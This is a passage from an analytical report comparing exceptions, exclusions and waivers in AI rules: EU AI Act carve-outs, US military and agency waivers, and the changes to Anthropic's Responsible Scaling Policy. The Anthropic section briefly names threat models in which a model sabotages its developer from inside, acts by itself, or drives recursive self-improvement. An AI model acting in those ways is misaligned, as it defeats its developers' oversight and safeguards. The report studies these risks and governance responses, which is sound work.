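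Another criticism is that the exceptions will differ between countries. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, member states define the listed crimes differently. The four-year threshold also depends on national sentencing, so the same conduct may allow police to search for a suspect in one country but not in another.

### Live and recorded searches compared

The table applies the six questions to an urgent live search and to a search of recorded footage under the rules that start in December 2027.

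| Question | Urgent live search | Recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | One of three listed purposes, and no possibility of asking first | A search for a suspect or convicted person; no urgency needed |
| Who decides? | Police start; a court or independent authority decides | Police start; a court or administrative authority decides. For initial identification, police alone |
| Before or after? | Police must ask within 24 hours | Police must ask beforehand or within 48 hours; never for initial identification |
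| When does it end? | On refusal or when no longer strictly necessary; no deadline for an answer | The same |
| Which protections remain? | National law, impact assessment, specific target, no decision on a match alone | Link to a specific crime, no decision on a match alone |
| Who is told? | Two national authorities after each use; the Commission and public through annual reports | The same two authorities, through annual reports and on request |

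The urgency procedure for live searches does not give the police a permanent way around the ban, because they cannot depart from it on their own judgement alone. They need authorisation even for a search that ended before the court replied. Refusals should also appear in the annual figures, whereas Article 46 does not require a regulator to report them. The lack of a deadline for the court's decision is still a serious weakness, since a slow court can let a search that should last hours run for days.

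The exemption for initial identification lets police bypass the authorisation requirement for any crime, as often as they like. They decide for themselves whether the facts are "objective and verifiable". Nobody has to approve the search, though a data protection authority can inspect the file later.

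## Exclusions and waivers for defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI used purely for national security. Police who start live facial recognition in an emergency must request authorisation within 24 hours, but the Act does not require this of an intelligence service that uses the same cameras for national security alone. The United States relies more on waivers, both for autonomous weapons and for AI in government agencies.

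### How the exclusion entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022, the national governments' joint position added defence and national security. The European Parliament left national security out of its position in June 2023 but accepted the exclusion in the final negotiations that December. Article 2(3) now excludes AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

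The governments based their legal argument on the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. For military systems, the Act's recitals add that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. Neither reason fully explains why the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, which means it covers private contractors as well as governments. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) traces almost the same wording to 2021, when governments tried to put it into an EU regulation on electronic communications that never became law. They were responding to a 2020 defeat in the EU's Court of Justice.

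### What "exclusively" means

The word "exclusively" applies to each sale and use of a system, not to the technology itself. If a company sells a face-matching system to both a police force and an intelligence service, the product must meet the Act's high-risk requirements once they begin to apply, because the company sells it partly for policing. The police must also follow the Act's rules for users, but the intelligence service is exempt from those rules as long as it uses the system only for national security.

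If the service later lends its system to detectives for a murder case, the Act covers that use, even if it is temporary. Under Recital 24, whoever uses the system for the new purpose must make sure it complies. The Act does not apply when an army uses a commercial product for defence.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that the exclusion will matter much in practice. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build their own systems, so they buy from companies that also have civilian or police customers. Such a company would have to develop one version that complies with the Act and another that does not, which may not be profitable.

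This is plausible for product design, but it does not address users' duties. An intelligence service that buys a compliant system can still use it without the authorisation, registration or reports that the Act requires of the police. Some firms also sell only to security agencies, so they have no civilian product to keep compliant.

The other worry is that governments will interpret "national security" too broadly. EU countries have no common definition of it, and critics expect some to apply it to border control. Vogiatzoglou points to the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several European governments bought, as a bad precedent for using national security to avoid EU oversight.

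### What the Court of Justice has refused to accept

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice decided two cases about phone and internet records and rejected governments' argument that EU law did not apply because the purpose was national security. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that required telecoms companies to hand over records in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to keep records on practically all their customers.

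The Court disagreed, holding that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. EU privacy law applies when a state makes companies keep or transmit data, but not when the state collects the data directly without imposing duties on companies.

The Court then allowed the governments a derogation instead of the exclusion they had asked for. A state may order companies to keep everyone's records only if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the state can renew it if the threat continues. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

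It also tried to separate national security from public security. National security concerns activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. Threats to national security differ in nature and seriousness from the general and permanent risk of tensions or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou finds this distinction hard to apply to AI, because a company designing a product cannot know whether its customer will face a specific threat or a general one.

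The French response suggests that the word "foreseeable" can be a weak limit. In October 2021, France ordered companies to keep records for one year because of a serious threat to national security, and it issued new one-year orders in the following years. Each order expires and a court can review it, but French customers have had little relief from data retention.

These rulings may not carry over to the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou argues that by extending the exclusion to private companies, Article 2(3) may contradict the Court's case law on the EU treaties, which would take precedence over the Act. But in 2020 the Court was interpreting a privacy directive that already regulated telecoms companies. It did not hold that every new EU law must cover companies working for security agencies, and a legislature can usually choose to regulate less. The exclusion would therefore probably survive a direct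 challenge.

The Court could still limit the exclusion in two ways. It reads security exceptions strictly, and in *Commission v Poland* (2020), about countries that had refused to take in asylum seekers, it expected governments to show that they needed the exception. It could treat the terms "exclusively" and "national security" the same way. Data protection law also still applies where the Court's 2020 reasoning does. In Vogiatzoglou's reading, an agency must follow EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights if its AI system uses personal data first collected by an internet provider or the police. Neither the AI Act nor data protection law covers a system that uses no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU.

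### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

The treaty's "related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", so a system with several purposes could qualify for the exclusion. Unlike the Act, the treaty adds a condition that the state's activities must remain consistent with international law, including human-rights obligations, and must respect democratic institutions. This condition creates no new duty, because those obligations already applied, and the treaty's exclusion for defence does not include it.

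Vogiatzoglou finds the exclusion hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no exclusion for national security. The exclusion does less harm than it might, because the European Court of Human Rights can still review a security agency's use of AI under the Convention, as it reviewed Britain's mass interception of communications in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021). The court found a violation there, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. But the new treaty could have set specific rules for AI in this area, and without them judges have to work from general rights such as privacy.

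### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The directive dates from 2012, and its latest known version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

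Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are put into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the design limits the risk of failure, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

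In cases of "urgent military need", any one of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent military need or set a time limit for a waiver.

The waiver covers the two approvals and the accompanying checklist. The separate duties to test the weapon realistically, design it for human judgment and carry out a legal review still apply, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests and legal review were adequate.

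The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was more explicit, since its waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause dropped that exception. The change may have little effect, because another paragraph still requires the military services to conduct a legal review, but readers now have to consult both parts of the directive to see this. The 2012 clause also required an urgent military "operational" need, while the 2023 clause omits the word "operational".

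Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The best argument for it is that a review by three busy officials could delay a weapon that troops need at once, but the directive already exempts many urgent cases. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles or drones to protect a base, a ship or a deployed vehicle need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only objects. The waiver matters mainly for weapons outside these defensive categories, where the argument for a review is stronger.

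Weapons can also avoid the review in ways that leave less of a record than a waiver. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines. A weapon also avoids review if officials classify it as semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes persistent disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, which could let officials classify borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. Officials must document a decision that a weapon needs no review, but only internally.

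### Waivers without a count

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many waivers it has granted. The closest it has come to giving a figure was in 2019, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet noted that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 update, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

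In Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the U.S. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The duty also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces the current one. The section does not require the notices to be published, so outsiders may still not learn how many waivers are issued.

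*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Department of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In August the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect since then, or whether it would keep the waiver clause.

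### The budget office's rules for high-impact AI

The civilian rules contain a more carefully limited waiver. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' use of AI. It calls a use "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for such uses: test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, ensure human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

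An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a specific system, after a written assessment of the risks in that case. The memo allows a waiver if following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first is a good ground for an exception because it serves the same purpose as the rule. For instance, a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital might show that switching off an alarm system for more testing would endanger patients. The second ground is much broader, and the agency itself judges which of its operations are critical.

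The officer must track the waivers centrally, report them to the budget office and publish a summary of each with its justification. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time, but the memo does not limit how long a waiver can last. The budget office does not appear to have withdrawn the memo or to have published a government-wide total of waivers.

These conditions do not apply to the most sensitive systems, because the memo excludes national security systems, including those used for intelligence work and the command of military forces. The United States therefore also uses exclusion, but it has separate rules for what it excludes, such as the directive on weapons, whereas the AI Act leaves such rules to EU member states.

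### When the ground is a race

The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026, goes further than either of these waivers. It set up a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The board was meant to address barriers including testing, certification, contracting and data sharing. The strategy appears to remain in force, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a count of the board's waivers.

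No particular event triggers this power. The strategy presents military AI as a race won by speed, and it tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using systems that do not behave fully as their users intend. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum of June 2026 had similar aims, which included removing barriers to rapid deployment and giving national-security staff access to the most advanced models without delay. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) placed the memorandum under the heading of American AI dominance, though the memorandum also held commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting their obligations.

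Competition with other states is a serious reason to move quickly, because American forces may suffer for the delay in a war if China fields a useful system two years earlier. But it is a poor trigger for a waiver, because it is always present and nobody expects it to end. A waiver based on competition also adds little in a real emergency, since the deputy secretary can already waive the senior review of a weapon when the military need is urgent. The board's power is most useful for projects that cannot show urgent military need.

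The two waiver powers may also overlap in a troubling way. Because Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, the board could arguably waive the directive's requirements for testing and internal legal review, which the directive's own waiver clause leaves in place. Statutes on weapons testing and the law of war would still bind the Pentagon. But Congress requires notice of waivers "under" the directive, and the Pentagon could argue that a waiver by the board does not count. The committees could respond that the new provision's heading refers more broadly to guidance on autonomy in weapons.

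### What a court or legislature can review

The table puts the six questions to the AI Act's exclusion and the three American waiver powers.

| Question | AI Act, Article 2(3) | Directive 3000.09 | Memo M-25-21 | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | An exclusively military, defence or national-security purpose | Urgent military need | More risk from compliance, or a serious obstacle to critical operations | A barrier to speed |
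| Who decides? | The agency or company at first; a court if someone sues | The deputy secretary of defense | The agency's chief AI officer | A Pentagon board |
| Before or after? | No approval needed | Before the skipped review | Before the skipped practice | Before the skipped requirement |
| When does it end? | When the purpose changes | No fixed date | No fixed date; the officer can revoke it | No known date |
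| Which protections remain? | Other law, including human-rights law | Testing, legal review, design for human judgment | Any practice not waived | Statutes and international law |
| Who is told? | Nobody under the Act | Congressional committees within 30 days | The budget office and the public | No known duty to tell outsiders |

In principle, waivers leave more to review than exclusions do. Someone challenging a waiver can examine a decision that has a date and usually a reason. An exclusion produces no such record, because nobody has to decide formally that a use is exempt.

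A European court can decide whether a use was really "exclusively" for national security and, if it was not, apply the EU AI Act in full. But a person affected must first find out about the use, which is very difficult when the system is secret. In the United States, a court may be unable to review even a known waiver, because internal directives generally give outsiders no enforceable rights and judges are reluctant to second-guess military decisions.

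American courts intervene when a statute applies and someone has suffered a clear harm. In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, called unprecedented coercion. A federal court in California ruled against one such designation in August, and an appeals court upheld another, under a different law, in September. A civilian injured abroad by an autonomous weapon would find it much harder to sue over a skipped review.

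Congress is better placed to review American waivers, if it learns of them. It can question officials, cut a weapon's funding or change the law. Liang reports that a Senate committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would write the Pentagon's review process into statute. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive that process, because it can waive only requirements that are not statutory. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

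The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. If the cut were made, the law could still require a weapon to be tested, with no waiver granted, while few people remained to check the results.

All three American powers are standing routes, because an official or board inside the department or agency that each rule binds can set the rule aside repeatedly, with no fixed end date. Congressional notice and publication make misuse easier to detect, but neither stops a waiver. The AI Act's exclusion is also a standing route where a security agency classifies its own uses and nobody outside learns enough to take the matter to court.

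## Anthropic: the clause on rivals from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has allowed for other developers' behaviour in its safety framework since the first edition. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Since 2026, its rivals' progress and safeguards have determined whether it must meet its strictest standards.

### The emergency passage of 2023

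The first edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels required stricter security and stricter limits on release. If Anthropic's models improved faster than it could build the safeguards for the next level, the company had to pause training.

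The idea came partly from ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea, describes the first goal as creating "forcing functions". If a company may not train a model until certain protections exist, it has an urgent reason to build them.

As an exception to this scheme, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful for stopping the actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

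A competitor with weaker safeguards and a better product would not have met this description. The justification was defensive, as Anthropic would move faster to help avert the catastrophe. But Anthropic would make the decision itself and only had to consult others. The passage also set no end date and did not specify which restrictions would still apply.

### The footnote of 2024

The second edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this passage with a footnote. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's models would then add only a little to the danger. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from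 AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

The 2024 trigger was much easier to meet, since the rival no longer had to be on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The justification was also weaker. In 2023 a looser rule had to help counter the danger, but the 2024 argument was about marginal risk, so the looser rule only had to add little to the danger. Anthropic also no longer had to consult governments before acting.

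Anthropic does not appear to have used either clause. In the same document, it publicly promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, still followed that principle. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after it had put the required safeguards in place and reassessed the model.

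### Version 3.0: plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has since amended it four times. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

The rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each capability threshold, a table lists the company's plans in one column and its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" in another. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

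The difference is greatest at the highest threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The industry recommendation is for a developer to make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own employees, up to the chief executive. The argument should also cover the model acting by itself. This would probably require roughly the fourth of the research institute RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

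Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is mostly a list of tasks. The company will complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the results. Anthropic could complete all of these substantial tasks and still be unable to show that the model is safe, and nothing in its own column requires it to stop in that case.

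Anthropic's plan is firmer at lower thresholds. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its existing ones, whatever its rivals do. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation for these models. The clause on rivals therefore matters most for future models, which could also do the most harm.

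Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can secure the result that all would prefer. It says that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

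The 2024 footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a rival's conduct. The new introduction omits this and describes the previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. The 2026 policy changed the default. The safeguards previously applied unless a rival's conduct justified an exception, whereas the strictest standards now bind Anthropic only if the situation among its rivals meets certain conditions.

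### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Those conditions are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". The first two of its three scenarios concern a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry recommendations. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
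- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to match the result, but it need not delay anything.

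Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model in January, when no competitor is close to having one, and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It must hold the model back. In June a rival with poor security announces it is weeks away from a similar model. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so the first duty ends. The second duty does not apply either, because one competitor lacks a strong safety argument. Anthropic may then proceed, even though its model is no safer than it was in January.

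Appendix A requires no pause if even one competitor is careless, because that removes both duties to delay. With several companies close together at the frontier, having at least one careless competitor is probably the most likely situation. The standards of evidence also favour going ahead. Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence before a duty to delay begins, but the duty that comes with leading ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that it leads.

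Anthropic concedes that these commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited", and that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Still, in the appendix it promises to be no less careful than competitors who can prove that they are careful, which could remove one of their reasons to cut corners.

The company may also do more than the appendix requires. After readers of version 3.0 found the wording unclear, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that Anthropic could pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" it, but created no duty to do so.

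### When marginal risk plays a major role

Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the reasoning more bluntly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "you should see the other guy".

Anthropic has to address this reasoning in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Extra disclosures apply if it concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then set out:

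- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing further;
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

The last item derives from the 2024 promise to lobby the US government. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. This should let readers distinguish a claim that its models are safe from a claim that they are no worse than others.

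The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and any decisions that follow from it. They then inform the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors. But if marginal risk plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

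This is a stronger check than either earlier clause had, because the Trust can refuse, but it has three gaps. First, Anthropic itself judges whether marginal risk played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Second, the Board and the Trust approve a report rather than a release, and Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it is unclear whether approval must always come first. Third, the Board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the Trust's veto without the Trust's consent, though the change would have to be public.

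Neither of the two Risk Reports published so far appears to have relied on marginal risk enough to need this approval. The February 2026 report covers each threat in turn and ends with an overall judgement of risks and benefits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that, for automated research, Anthropic argued that the absolute risk was low. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. It based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the automated tests had become too easy to be informative.

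Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August discusses both absolute and marginal risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed this and noted that the Trust had not used its power to request an external review. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report rated none of its four threats above "low", although two of the ratings had risen since February. Because Anthropic considers its absolute risk low, it has little need to rely on a comparison with its rivals, even though the report discusses marginal risk.

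The extra safeguards therefore depend on an honest assessment of absolute risk. If Anthropic underestimates that risk, or relies on a weak test of it, the Board and the Trust do not have to vote.

### Changing the rule by redefining it

Anthropic has also changed its policy's requirements by redefining terms, without reference to rivals. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

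On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

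Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. It said the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to this risk. The danger from automated research was that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which did not depend on theft.

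These reasons are plausible, but they do not explain the timing. If insiders never belonged in the standard, Anthropic could have removed them before it was about to need the standard. The published explanation does not show whether the release led staff to examine the requirement closely for the first time or gave them a reason to relax it.

The July 2026 change affected the threshold on which Appendix A depends. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines that acceleration as a doubling, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. If the baseline is a ninefold improvement each year, a doubling means a roughly 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one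 year.

Version 3.1 compared actual progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas before it only had to seem that it "could".

Suppose, for example, that AI capabilities once improved ninefold a year without AI's help, but would now improve only threefold without it. With AI's help, they improve ninefold. The old comparison would count this as a doubling, because it fits two years of threefold improvement into one. Under the new comparison, capabilities would have to improve 81-fold in a year, which equals two years of progress at the fastest earlier rate.

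Anthropic said the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same pace. This reasoning is coherent, but it makes the threshold a poorer measure of how much the company relies on AI to do its research, and that reliance is itself dangerous if the AI is untrustworthy.

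The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before 15 July, the date that the August Risk Report covers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models at that date was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

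The result is so close to the line that the definition can decide whether it crosses. Outsiders also cannot easily check the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

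### The threshold met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold even under the stricter definition. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes, the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it was uncertain but that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

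The consequences for Appendix A are less clear. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic did not identify such a model in the filing. But the first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The company was still evaluating the implications and does not appear to have announced which scenario, if any, applies.

Neither duty to delay is likely to apply. The first would require clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point, which Anthropic would struggle to find because OpenAI and Google release models of comparable strength. The second would require strong evidence that every such competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The determination has a more certain effect on transparency. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside safety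 researcher would need, the policy requires a full external review.

Anthropic then held models back without relying on the appendix. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is the kind of voluntary caution that version 3.1 mentions. No clause requires it, so no clause determines when it may end.

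### Broken promise or honest correction

Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge in version 3.0, and critics called the change a broken commitment. Their case is stronger than the 2024 footnote might suggest. The footnote allowed an exception only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and with serious danger to the world. Anthropic changed the rule without announcing that this had happened, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

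Critics can also reasonably object to the timing. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak, and Anthropic gave its promise up just as it might have become harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its existing thresholds, for automating the work of entry-level researchers. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

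Anthropic replies that keeping the promise could have made the world less safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Amodei also wants the industry to slow down, and proposes legal "speed limits" on AI improving itself.

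This position is consistent, because a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too. It still leaves open why the company could not keep a narrower promise. The argument that a lone pause lets the least careful set the pace is mainly about development, since a company that stops training falls behind and can no longer study the most advanced models. A company that only withholds a dangerous model from the public loses revenue and influence, but can continue its research. Anthropic's decision in November suggests that it can bear those losses for at least some time. It could have made the duty to pause training depend on its rivals and kept an unconditional duty not to release a model without adequate safeguards. (Whether the argument is sound even for training is a larger question.)

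The research organisation GovAI took a position between the critics and the company. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow in practice. GovAI valued the transparency of the Risk Reports and the public safety roadmap, but noted that both still largely rely on Anthropic's own account. It worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting similar reports. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes and how other companies reacted.

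The point about honesty is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. If there was a fair chance that it would have paused, the company gave up something of value. Even without a pause, the old promise pushed staff to build safeguards by a deadline. Anthropic hopes that its Frontier Safety Roadmap will now serve this purpose, but it describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not "hard commitments", and the penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

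Further changes are likely soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised a policy framework on the speed of AI research in its October roadmap, because rules on releasing dangerous models may not be enough. The framework could restore a duty to slow down, or make that duty depend on rivals as well.

### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

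The table compares the emergency passage of 2023 with version 3.4. Separate documents cover Anthropic's legal duties.

| Question | First edition, 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Nothing, for going ahead without meeting the industry recommendations, unless Appendix A applies |
| Who decides? | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
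| Before or after? | Consultation before; no outside approval | Approval of a Risk Report, possibly after a release |
| When does it end? | No date | No date; the duty to delay may itself end when the lead is lost |
| Which protections remain? | Not specified | Existing ASL-3 protections, the company's own plans and Risk Reports |
| Who is told? | Governments, and the public as far as possible | The public, in redacted reports; at least 200 employees see the full text |

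The current text is better on notice and internal approval, because it requires regular reports whether or not anyone declares an emergency and lets the Trust refuse a decision that depends on marginal risk. But the 2023 text had a much narrower trigger, and that difference matters more for a company under constant commercial pressure.

The 2023 passage already left the final decision to Anthropic and set no end date, and Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the first two editions, quotes the 2024 rule, still in force, that the Board approves changes in consultation with the Trust. The policy has therefore always let Anthropic depart from its requirements, but in 2023 this required an extraordinary event or a public amendment. Anthropic can now go ahead without meeting its strictest standards whenever a careless rival is close behind.

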